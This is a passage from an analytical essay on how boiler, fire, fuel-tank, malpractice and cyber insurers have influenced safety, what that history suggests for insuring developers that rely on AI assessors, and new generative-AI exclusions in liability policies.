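An inspector looked for cracked or burned plates, corrosion, leaking seams and loose supports. He checked for scale, a mineral crust that stops water from cooling the metal, and made sure the safety valve and gauges worked. He could also fill the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it held. *The Locomotive*, Hartford Steam Boiler's journal, reported that in November 1889 the company's inspectors visited 9,204 boilers, examined 3,552 of them inside and out, and gave 640 the water test. They found 8,746 defects, called 681 dangerous and judged 36 boilers unsafe for further use.

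Many of the 36 unsafe boilers would probably have survived for some time, so they can't be counted as 36 prevented explosions. They were about one in 250 of the boilers visited in a single month, whereas even at the higher British estimate only one boiler in 2,000 exploded in a whole year. Still, the inspectors clearly found defects that owners had missed or tolerated. Fitch reproduces a table for 1915 that lists 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Over ten years, the inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects and classed about 184,000 as dangerous.

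Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* provides evidence on whether inspectors were looking for the right things. Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, had collected reports of 1,046 explosions by 1866 and could assign a cause to 649 of them. Only nine resulted from outside events such as lightning. Wear and corrosion caused 145, faulty construction or neglected repairs 125, and the collapse of internal tubes 119. A competent inspector had a reasonable chance of finding most of those faults beforehand.

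The remaining causes were harder for inspectors to control because they visited only occasionally. Marten attributed 137 explosions to excessive pressure, often because somebody had wedged or overloaded the safety valve, and 114 mainly to low water or scale. Together they made up nearly two-fifths of the explosions with a known cause. Many depended on what the attendant did between visits, so British trade unions wanted the state to certify boiler attendants. Hartford's inspectors dealt with the problem when they happened to see it. An early company report, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company*, mentions two engineers whose employers promptly dismissed them after inspectors found them drunk on duty.

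The same report lists nine serious explosions in a month, none of them in a boiler under Hartford's care. This is weak evidence, because at the British rate even a company with 10,000 boilers would expect only two to five explosions a year, and none in most months.

### Paying for inspection and suspending cover

Boiler insurers spent an unusually large share of their money on inspection, which Fitch says took about half of all premiums. Smith's *Boiler and Machinery Insurance*, an actuarial paper from about 1942, reports that American shareholder-owned insurers earned $38.2 million in boiler premiums from 1937 to 1941, spent 41% of it on inspection and paid only 12% in claims. Most of the rest went on commissions, administration and taxes, and the companies made a small loss.

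| Type of insurance, 1937–41 | Share of premium spent on inspection | Share of premium paid in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 41% | 12% |
| Other machinery, such as engines and turbines | 18% | 27% |

The boiler insurers spent more than three dollars on inspection for every dollar of claims. Fitch believed that claims would rise greatly if inspection were cut, and competing companies kept paying for it, which suggests that they agreed. But stronger boilers could also have kept claims low, and customers wanted the inspections for their own sake.

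Under Fitch's pricing formula, customers paid for inspection however little insurance they bought. He charged $25 per boiler for inspection and expenses, then $2 for each $1,000 of cover, plus another ten cents per $1,000 for each boiler. A firm with three boilers and $20,000 of cover would have paid $121, made up of $75 for inspection and expenses and $46 for the cover, with an adjustment for the cost of travel in its district. The $75 stayed the same if the firm bought only $5,000 of cover. This dealt with part of the problem that British insurers had with their £100 policies, since the insurer no longer had to cover the cost of a visit from a tiny premium.

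Selling inspection as a service may also have protected insurers from the free-riding that Abraham and Schwarcz describe. A rival could copy Hartford's advice on how to build a boiler without paying for the research, but it could not copy an inspection of a particular mill's boiler, and the customer who benefited from that inspection paid for it.

American insurers also gained a power that their British predecessors had lacked. Smith explains that the standard boiler policy let any representative of the insurer suspend cover at once, by written notice, on finding a dangerous condition. The clause still appears in Hartford Steam Boiler's *Equipment Breakdown Coverage* (2015). The inspector need not wait for the policy to expire or for head office to agree. The insurer refunds the premium for the suspended period, but the suspension takes effect even if the insurer has not yet offered the refund.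 Cover resumes only when the insurer formally adds the equipment back to the policy.

The clause stops only the insurance, although Smith thought it allowed an insurer to stop the use of a dangerous machine immediately. An owner can keep running the boiler without cover, as some British owners had already done by 1870, unless a lender or customer objects or the law forbids it. The clause still improves on a refusal to renew, because the owner bears the whole risk from the day of the notice instead of months later. An insurer could write a similar power into a policy for a developer that relies on an AI assessor.

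### From company standards to state law

Hartford's inspectors kept seeing the same bad designs, and the company began to set standards for new boilers. According to Munich Re, these "Hartford Standards" became widely used as specifications. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its first code for testing boilers soon after its founding in 1880, according to Design World. But neither an insurer nor a professional society could force its standards on an owner who didn't want its policy or approval.

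States began to make boiler safety compulsory after deadly accidents. According to Fitch, an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905 injured 175 people, 58 of whom died. Massachusetts adopted legal rules for boilers two years later. Farm Collector attributes Ohio's boiler law to a 1910 explosion at a sheet-metal works in Canton, where three boilers burst at the same moment and killed at least fifteen people.

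States now had different rules, which was awkward for manufacturers selling across the country. ASME's boiler code of 1915 gave them one set of construction standards, but ASME had no authority to enforce it. In December 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, met his counterparts from other jurisdictions to plan a common organisation. This became the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members enforce the law in their own states and cities. A manufacturer can register a boiler with the Board after an inspector commissioned by the Board has checked its construction, and most American jurisdictions require registration before installation.

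Insurers' inspectors still have a role in this system. In its 2015 policy, Hartford Steam Boiler promises to carry out for the customer any inspection that state or city boiler rules require. This gives the state engineers it doesn't have to employ, and they visit owners who might never have asked for them. The same clause includes the disclaimer "We do not warrant that conditions are safe or healthful." An insurer will pay for covered damage, but it does not want a court to treat its inspection as a promise of safety.

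The American figures do not show that Hartford reduced boiler explosions nationwide. Explosions rose from about 90 a year in the 1850s to 170 in 1880, according to company records that Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed in 1881. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 for 1880, so the counts are approximate.

| Country and period | Recorded explosions a year | Deaths a year |
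|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1840–49 | 10 | 21 |
| Britain, 1850–59 | 25 | 49 |
| Britain, 1860–69 | 48 | 71 |
| Britain, 1881–85 | 38 | 33 |
| United States, 1880 | 170 | 259 |

The engineering handbook *Steam* reports 198 American boiler explosions in 1887 and a yearly average that had barely changed for ten years. Industry was growing quickly, so a steady number of explosions probably means that the average boiler was becoming safer. Nobody can calculate how much safer without knowing how many boilers were in use, and better manufacture alone could explain the improvement.

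Railways mostly ran locomotives without boiler insurance, which makes them a useful comparison. Fitch reports that locomotives had exploded often and at great cost. A few years before he wrote, a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, began to require its approval of their design, construction and inspection. He reports that explosions fell noticeably within a year or two. That is a short period, and new locomotives may have been better anyway, but the drop suggests that government inspectors could reduce explosions without an insurer's financial stake.

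Hartford probably contributed most before the states acted. It trained inspectors, recorded what they found and worked out which designs failed, which gave legislators an established practice to adopt. The law then extended inspection to owners who had not bought insurance.

### Fire insurers, laboratories and graded towns

Fire insurance has an older example of customers who wanted credit for their precautions. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, failed to get a lower premium after making his mill safer, so he and other owners formed their own insurer, the first of the factory mutuals. These companies inspected members' mills and turned away owners who would not meet their standards. Later in the century they pressed members to install automatic sprinklers. They returned to members any premium left over after fire losses.

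The factory mutuals' low losses, like Hartford's, have two possible explanations. An insurer that refuses dangerous mills will pay fewer claims even if no mill becomes safer. The refusals reduce fires only if some owners improve their mills to join, or go out of business because they can't join.

Electricity was a hazard that few fire insurers understood. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment. UL publishes standards and tests manufacturers' products against them. It lists the products that pass and lets their manufacturers use the UL mark. No general law requires the mark, but wholesalers and retailers look for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) treats UL as a model for AI standards.

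In 1896, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes for buildings and wiring. CSIS points out that these codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments usually do, partly because insurers charge less for property in places that enforce them well.

The Insurance Services Office grades American communities on two scales. Under its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, a community can earn up to 105.5 points for its emergency communications, water supply, and the equipment and training of its fire department. Under a second schedule, the office uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to assess how well the community adopts and enforces building codes. A good grade lowers premiums for property owners across the community.

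Grading gives an insurer influence over precautions that no single customer controls. One shopkeeper can buy a fire extinguisher but cannot lay a new water main. If a poor grade raises everyone's premium, a mayor has a better argument for spending money on the water main. Trout and colleagues say that the discounts exist because the schedules work, and they cite an estimate by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting up-to-date building codes brings $11 of benefit for each dollar of cost. That estimate supports the codes, but it does not show that towns adopted them because insurers were grading them.

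CSIS also acknowledges the objection that private rule-makers answer to no voters and need not consider any interest beyond their own losses. This could matter in fire safety, where sprinklers protect both the building and the people in it, but an extra staircase may save many lives without reducing the property insurer's losses.

### How a safety device became a legal requirement

Arc-fault circuit interrupters show how a private test can become law. Damaged wiring can produce an arc, a small electrical discharge through the air that is hot enough to start a fire. An ordinary circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, so it may not react to an arc, which may draw very little current. An arc-fault interrupter detects an arc's irregular pattern of current and cuts the power.

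UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard for it, UL 1699, in late 1996, which gave manufacturers fixed requirements to meet. UL could list devices that passed its tests, so builders and electricians could recognise a good one without testing it themselves.

In 1999 the National Fire Protection Association added a requirement for arc-fault circuit interrupters to its National Electrical Code, at first for bedroom circuits in new homes. The code was a model that became binding only where a state or city adopted that edition. Local officials there could then reject wiring that lacked the device. Insurers influenced this process through organisations they had founded a century earlier and through the grading of local enforcement, without having to inspect the houses.

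Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues note that residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, and offer this as an example of standards that save lives.

The fall of about 27% does not show that the devices caused it. The requirement applied mainly to new wiring, and most Americans in 2019 lived in homes built before 1999. If a quarter of homes had the devices, and the devices prevented half of the electrical fires in those homes, the national total would have fallen by about an eighth, less than half of the actual fall. Even an eighth would be a high estimate, because newer homes have newer wiring and would have fewer electrical fires anyway. Safer appliances and changes in home heating could also have contributed. Comparing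 similar houses built just before and just after a state adopted the requirement would be much more informative.

The process took about four years from investigation to model code, which was quick for building regulation. Trout and colleagues accept that standards for AI agents would have to change far faster. A circuit breaker works the same way for years after it is installed, but an AI developer may replace the model inside a product several times in the period UL and the fire association needed for one device.

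### Conditions that helped the insurers

Boiler and fire insurers could usually see defects, such as corrosion on a boiler plate or a lack of sprinklers in a mill. Defects also tended to develop slowly, so a boiler that passed inspection in spring was in much the same condition in autumn.

Boiler inspection did not catch every defect. Some old boilers have lap seams, where the edges of two plates overlap, and cracks can grow there for many years without showing on the surface. According to Farm Collector, an ordinary inspection misses these cracks, and finding them reliably takes X-rays or cutting a notch in the seam. ASME's code therefore bars lap-seam boilers more than twenty years old from high-pressure service. An AI assessor's blind spot is similarly hard to see, and an insurer that could not test for it might also have to rely on a crude limit, such as refusing cover for the most dangerous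 uses.

Losses were also frequent enough to learn from. Marten could sort hundreds of explosions by cause. Hartford also had records of more than 100,000 defects a year, which mattered because any one insurer would have learned slowly from explosions alone. AI assessors will make plenty of small mistakes, and an insurer could learn from them in the same way if the mistakes that cause disasters resemble the small ones.

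It also helped that the inspector's employer often paid for his mistakes. This seems to have affected how well insurers inspected, since some British insurers skipped visits when they had only £100 at risk. But it was not essential everywhere. Federal inspectors seem to have made locomotives safer without it. UL does not pay when a house burns down either, and it now earns fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests. But it has a reputation to protect, and many buyers and officials would notice if products with its mark kept catching fire. An assessor that certifies against very rare disasters would be corrected this way much less often.

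Finally, most losses were independent, meaning that one accident did not make another more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 30,000 boilers, each with a one in 3,000 chance of exploding in a year, so it expects ten explosions a year. If the explosions are independent, the chance of more than twenty in a year is only about one in 600, so the insurer knows roughly how much money to keep in reserve. If all the boilers shared a hidden flaw that caused 3,000 of them to explode together once every 300 years, the average would still be ten a year, but the insurer would look very profitable for a long time and then fail.

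Boilers sometimes exploded together. Fitch mentions seven at a traction company's plant in St. Louis and thirty-six at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, in 1894. But the boilers in such explosions stood side by side, usually on one owner's premises, so the insurer could see the danger and limit its cover for the site. Fitch thought the risk of catastrophe was incomparably smaller for boilers than for fire.

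A conflagration, a fire that spreads through a whole district, is a much more serious exception. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed about 17,000 buildings and put dozens of insurers out of business. Losses within a town were not independent, because inspecting one customer's building carefully was little help if the fire spread from the next street.

Fire losses in different towns were mostly independent. An insurer with 1,000 buildings in Chicago could lose everything in two days, but one with ten buildings in each of a hundred towns could survive the loss of any one town. Fire insurers could map their risks and limit how much they covered in each district. They could also address the shared cause of losses within a town, which was small fires growing into conflagrations. The present fire-suppression schedule, which descends from one that fire underwriters issued in 1915, measures the water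 supplies and fire brigades that prevent this. Fire insurance survived without full independence because each disaster had a geographical limit.

A flaw in an AI assessor has no such limit and could affect customers in every country at once. To spread its risk, an insurer would have to cover developers whose assessors are unlikely to share the same flaws. That may be difficult. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business deployments. If most assessors run on those models too, an insurer with customers worldwide could be about as exposed as a fire insurer whose buildings are all in three towns.

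## Statistical studies of insurers and accident rates

Nobody can tell from the boiler records how much the insurers contributed to safety. To measure an insurer's effect, a researcher needs to compare similar owners who face the same hazard but have different insurance. One of the few studies to do this is about petrol leaking from underground tanks in the American Midwest.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

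Petrol stations store fuel in buried tanks. Older tanks are often bare steel, which rusts, and leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. Cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a small station can afford, so federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to show that they could pay. They could either buy insurance with at least $1 million of cover for each leak or join a state fund that offered similar cover.

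Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds on almost identical terms. Such funds typically charged $100 a year for each tank, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax covered the rest of their costs. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

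Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) calculate in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* that if a privately insured station replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early, the owner would save about $3,300 in premiums and pay about $2,700, mainly in interest. An owner in a state fund would have paid the same amount and saved nothing in premiums.

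They then compared reported leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change, leaving out 1995 itself.

| State | Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

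Leaks declined everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's rate fell more than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

The comparison is unusually fair because owners did not choose which system to join. Where a state fund existed, nearly all owners used it because taxpayers bore most of the cost. When Michigan closed its fund, careful and careless owners moved to private insurance together. The state was forecasting thousands of new claims, so an expected drop in leaks was not its reason for closing the fund.

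About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, which cut the number of tanks they used by 16% while similar stations in Illinois barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had leaked more, so the insurers reduced leaks partly by making the worst stations too expensive to run.

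Michigan also had more room to improve. Before the change, its long-running stations had nearly twice as many tanks over twenty years old as those in Illinois. If Michigan's leak rate had fallen by the same 46% as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 per 100 facilities. Measured against that figure, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. That is still a large effect, and Michigan did more than catch up, since its rate was lower than Illinois's in most years after 1995.

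A harder problem is that only one state, Michigan, changed its system. The data cover tens of thousands of facilities, but anything else that happened in Michigan in 1995 could have affected all the facilities there at once. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds. Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, because one insurer raised premiums by 10% to 20% after a leak. Yin and colleagues think concealment was rare, since failing to report a leak carried a penalty of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

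The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones. In terms of Trout's model, Michigan's insurers raised care above its level under the flat-fee fund, but they may only have undone the moral hazard the fund had created. Their task was also easy, because an underwriter can learn a tank's age and material from a form, whereas no form lists an AI assessor's miss rate.

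Yin and colleagues mention a less encouraging result from 1995, when Wheelock and Wilson found that banks in a Kansas deposit insurance scheme were more likely to fail than banks outside it. They could not tell whether moral hazard or adverse selection was responsible. Anyone comparing insured and uninsured AI developers would have the same difficulty, whichever group had more accidents.

### Pooled claims in anaesthesia

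Insurers can also improve safety by letting other people read their files. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, and their premiums were rising sharply. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, the president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project, which its director describes in Cheney (1999), *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*.

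Serious accidents under anaesthetic are so rare that a single hospital can learn little from its own. But malpractice insurers had files from hospitals all over the country, containing medical records, witness statements, expert opinions and settlement costs. Volunteer anaesthetists visited the insurers and summarised each finished claim on a standard form. The society, rather than the insurers, paid for the work. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

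The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six of the patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage, even though the staff had responded appropriately. The researchers suspected that chest compressions were not sending enough blood to the brain, and recommended giving adrenaline sooner. A hospital that saw only one such case would probably have blamed bad luck.

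Breathing problems caused many more of the claims. Often the patient had received too little air, or the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The society considered these findings when it wrote standards requiring pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, and carbon dioxide monitors, which show whether the tube is in the right place. Cheney says the project's claims were the only substantial national evidence available at the time, but doesn't say the standards depended on the project.

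Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, reported that some malpractice insurers had agreed to give discounts to anaesthetists who followed the monitoring standards. Trout and colleagues put the discounts at 15% to 25%.

Anaesthesia seems to have become much safer. Deaths and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, reported that one national insurer had gone from charging anaesthetists five times its lowest rate for doctors to three and a half times. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people regard the project as a major cause.

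This evidence is much weaker than Michigan's because it has no comparison group. The project also had no count of patients who received an anaesthetic, so it could not calculate an accident rate. Suppose insurers received 100 claims in one period, 56 of them for death or brain damage. If the next period brought another 56 severe claims but minor claims rose from 44 to 125, the share of severe claims would fall to 31% even though patients were no safer. Cheney acknowledges this possibility, although he thinks the drop in premiums points to a real reduction in severe injuries.

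The claims allow a partial comparison, because better monitors should help staff notice that a patient is getting too little air but do little for a patient whose windpipe is hard to reach with a tube. Among the most serious claims, those involving too little air became less common, while those involving difficult tube placement stayed about as common. This suggests that the monitors worked, but hospitals had been buying them since the mid-1980s for their own reasons, so the insurers may have contributed little beyond their claim files and some discounts.

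The project is still a good model for learning about accidents that any one firm rarely sees, and the same approach could work for mistakes by AI assessors. But it was slow compared with how fast AI changes. Claims usually reached the database about five years after the injury, so by 1999 Cheney had too few recent claims to judge guidelines the society had published in 1993.

American car insurers also publish safety ratings based on their crash tests. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. They attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the insurers' ratings encouraged. But every manufacturer faced the same ratings, so there are no unrated cars for comparison.

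### The dispute over cyber insurance

People who discuss AI insurance most often compare it with cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures. Both involve software that changes quickly, losses that firms prefer not to disclose, and a few suppliers whose failure could affect thousands of customers at once.

The cyber insurance market has grown but remains small relative to the losses. Trout and colleagues report that worldwide premiums have only just reached $16 billion a year and that insurers pass about half of this to reinsurers. They cite estimates that insurance covers 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Even an insured company recovers only 28% of its losses from an average breach. In its report *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), the insurer Allianz Commercial expects the market to approach $30 billion by the end of the decade.

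In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers have done little to make their customers more secure. For a long time, American companies rarely had to report attacks unless the attackers had taken personal data. Insurers therefore began by covering data breaches, for which they had some figures. When they expanded into other losses, they found that attackers changed their methods too often for past claims to predict future losses reliably. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

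Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They used questionnaires to check for safeguards such as encryption but often missed how a company had set them up. Most premiums depended on the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. An insurer that examined a customer more closely risked losing it to a less demanding rival. A questionnaire about human review of AI assessors could likewise miss how the review is done.

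Even insurers willing to insist on precautions often did not know which ones worked. Their claims files, which lawyers sometimes kept incomplete, did not always record which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers helped customers limit their liability without much reducing their risk, and they expect the same for many kinds of AI. They would prefer laws that require companies to report incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

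Schwarcz and Wolff explain persuasively why cyber insurance might fail to improve security, but they don't measure whether it did. They do not compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. Insurers' practices also vary more than Schwarcz and Wolff's summary suggests. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Some insurers also use automated scans, mainly for smaller customers.

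### What a low loss ratio can mean

Trout and colleagues think that the better cyber insurers reduce losses. Using American regulators' data for 2018 to 2024, they sorted the 20 largest cyber insurance groups into quartiles by loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer has paid or expects to pay divided by the premiums it has earned. The quartile with the lowest ratios was consistently more than 20% below the market. During the ransomware surge, the gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take these figures as a sign that disciplined underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

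But an insurer can lower its loss ratio without preventing any losses. Suppose its customers pay $10 million in premiums and lose $6 million to attacks, and the insurer covers the full $6 million.

| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims paid | Loss ratio | Losses of the original customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $10 million | $6 million | 60% | $6 million |
| Raises prices by half | $15 million | $6 million | 40% | $6 million |
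| Drops its riskiest customers | $8 million | $3.2 million | 40% | $6 million |
| Excludes a third of the losses | $10 million | $4 million | 40% | $6 million |
| Gets customers to fix their weaknesses | $10 million | $4 million | 40% | $4 million |

Only the last insurer has made anyone safer, although stricter selection could help indirectly, as it may have done with the factory mutuals. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone can't explain such large differences, and also credit selection, required safeguards and advice. They may be right, but we can't separate these causes using the loss ratios.

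Another weakness is that the quartiles group insurers by the result they are supposed to explain. Some insurers will have a better year than others even if all are equally good. If 20 insurers had the same prices and equally secure customers, and their loss ratios varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the luckiest five would average about 60 points lower than the unluckiest five. The actual gap of 53 points in 2019 is therefore no evidence of skill unless luck affects cyber claims much less than this example assumes.

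The wider gap in 2020 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it could have grown without any insurer getting better at preventing attacks. If claims rose by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would rise by 40%, and a gap of 53 points would become 74. Trout and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of the gap to higher premiums, so they accept that prices affect the measure.

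Following the same insurers over several years would be more informative, because it would show whether those that helped customers with security continued to have low ratios. Trout and colleagues name two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, which combine insurance with prevention services and report low ratios. But a researcher would also need to know how often their customers suffered attacks and how secure those customers were when they first bought a policy.

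### The German figures

Trout and colleagues also cite German figures in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Taken at face value, insured businesses' losses were about half what they would have been had they followed the national trend (170 rather than 350, from a starting value of 100).

Trout and colleagues describe this as a survey of German businesses, but in their source, Allianz Commercial compares the 70%, which comes from insurance industry figures, with an estimate of the economic impact of cybercrime. The two may not count the same losses. For example, a company with €1 million of cover might lose €1 million in one attack and €3.5 million in another four years later. Its loss has grown by 250%, but its insurer pays €1 million both times. If the industry's figures reflect what insurers paid, policy limits could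 account for some of the difference.

If the 70% is growth in insured companies' total losses, and many more companies bought insurance during those years, the typical insured company's losses may have grown by less than 70%. This may not be true if the newly insured companies were small firms with little to lose.

Insured companies may also have been more careful before they bought insurance. Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance and so has an interest in the result, says that buyers tend to be aware of risk and more willing to invest in security. It also cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 7% of highly resilient organisations said they had no cyber insurance. That could mean that insurance makes organisations resilient or that resilient organisations buy insurance, and the same uncertainty applies to Manchester's boiler owners in 1870.

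There is better evidence that precautions themselves can work. In an example from Allianz Commercial, an attack on a manufacturer with 2,000 employees might cost about €20,000 if the company detects the intruder early, but could reach €20 million if the intruder takes over its systems and encrypts its data. An insurer that got its customers to install good detection could therefore prevent large losses. In the first half of 2025, the average severity of Allianz Commercial's cyber claims fell by more than half, which it attributes mainly to customers' spending on security. But this record covers only six months at one insurer, and police had broken up some of the leading ransomware gangs the year before, which may also have contributed to the fall.

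Better security at insured companies can also send criminals elsewhere. Michael Daum, who runs cyber claims at Allianz Commercial, says that attackers are turning to companies with weaker defences and that the firms Allianz uses to handle attacks are busy mostly with smaller and uninsured victims. In the German comparison, this displacement would look like a success for insurance, since insured losses would slow while other losses grew. Insurance may even encourage crime if criminals expect insured victims to pay, in which case total harm could rise while insured companies appeared to be doing well.

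The German figures fit Trout and colleagues' view, but they also fit a market in which insurers had little effect on security. AI policymakers therefore cannot tell from cyber insurance whether insurers improve security.

### Measuring a risk with few past losses

Michigan alone had well over a thousand leaks a year before 1995, enough to measure a moderate change. Serious failures caused by AI assessors will hopefully be far rarer. Suppose 100 AI developers are insured and 100 similar ones are not, each uninsured developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure every year, and insurance halves this chance. Over five years, the expected number of failures would be five in the uninsured group and two or three in the insured group. But the insured group would have an almost one in four chance of at least as many failures as the uninsured group, in which case insurance would appear not to reduce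 failures.

The researcher would need about 46 expected failures in the uninsured group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 100 developers in each group, that would take 46 years. Studying more developers would shorten the wait, but few companies build the most capable systems. A study that found no effect after five years would therefore be poor evidence that insurance doesn't work.

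Simple comparisons over time could mislead in the other direction. From 2023 to 2025, according to an index that Trout and colleagues built from public data, AI incidents roughly doubled each year while use of AI grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. But if the trend is real, a developer that bought insurance in 2023 would probably have had fewer incidents per use by 2025 even if its insurer had done nothing. Tank leaks also fell in states that kept their public funds, which is why the Michigan study needed Illinois and Indiana for comparison.

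Researchers could learn sooner by measuring what developers do instead of waiting for disasters. In Michigan, for example, they could count the tanks that owners removed. An insurer could likewise plant defects and count how often developers catch the ones an AI assessor has passed as safe. It could require independent human checks at a randomly chosen half of its customers this year and at the rest next year. Random selection would make the comparison fair, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

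Such a trial could show within months whether the requirement helps developers catch an assessor's mistakes. Its results would apply to preventing disasters only to the extent that the planted defects resemble the ones that cause disasters.

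## AI exclusions in standard insurance policies

An insurer can insist on human checks of an AI assessor only if it has agreed to cover the assessor's mistakes. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that lets them refuse this cover by excluding losses connected with generative AI from ordinary business policies. Generative AI produces content such as text, images and code, and includes assessors built on language models. The wording is only a few lines long, but lawyers already disagree about how much it excludes.

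### Silent cover

Most business policies in use today do not mention AI. A general liability policy covers injuries whatever their cause, subject to its exclusions, so it can cover an injury that AI helped to cause. Coverage of AI losses under a policy that doesn't mention AI is called silent cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary policies covered AI losses for most of the time that businesses were adopting AI because they did not exclude them.

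Silent cover leaves insurers carrying a risk they haven't priced. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers couldn't always tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business. A manufacturer that replaces its safety engineers with an AI assessor may therefore pay the same premium as before, much as the owner of a rusting tank in Michigan's state fund paid the same fee as everyone else.

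Policyholders can't depend on cover from policies that don't mention AI either. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September 2026, which could lead to disputes over claims. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, advice to businesses from the law firm Shumaker, lists objections that an insurer can raise even without an AI exclusion. The insurer might argue that a company deployed its AI system on purpose, so the resulting injury wasn't an accident, or that the AI's advice was a professional service that the policy excludes.

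In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, examined whether eight kinds of business policy covered 14 kinds of AI risk. CSIS reports that cover was available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited in another nine. Many of the gaps probably have little to do with AI, since a policy for company directors would not normally pay for physical injury, whatever the cause. Physical injury and property damage from AI defects were among the few risks with cover available, under general and product liability policies, but insurers can now exclude both.

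### The three standard forms

The general liability form has two main parts. Coverage A pays for physical injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, invasion of privacy and the misuse of someone else's advertising ideas, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. A company can also buy separate cover for harm from goods it has sold or work it has finished, called "products and completed operations" cover.

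The Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk, published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025. Each is an optional endorsement, a page that an insurer can attach to a policy to change its terms. CG 40 47 excludes losses arising from generative AI under both Coverage A and Coverage B, while CG 40 48 excludes them only under Coverage B. CG 35 08 excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI under the separate products cover.

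CG 35 08, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), uses one short sentence to withdraw cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. All three forms define generative AI broadly to include any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, reports that Verisk based the definition on ones from government sources and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators.

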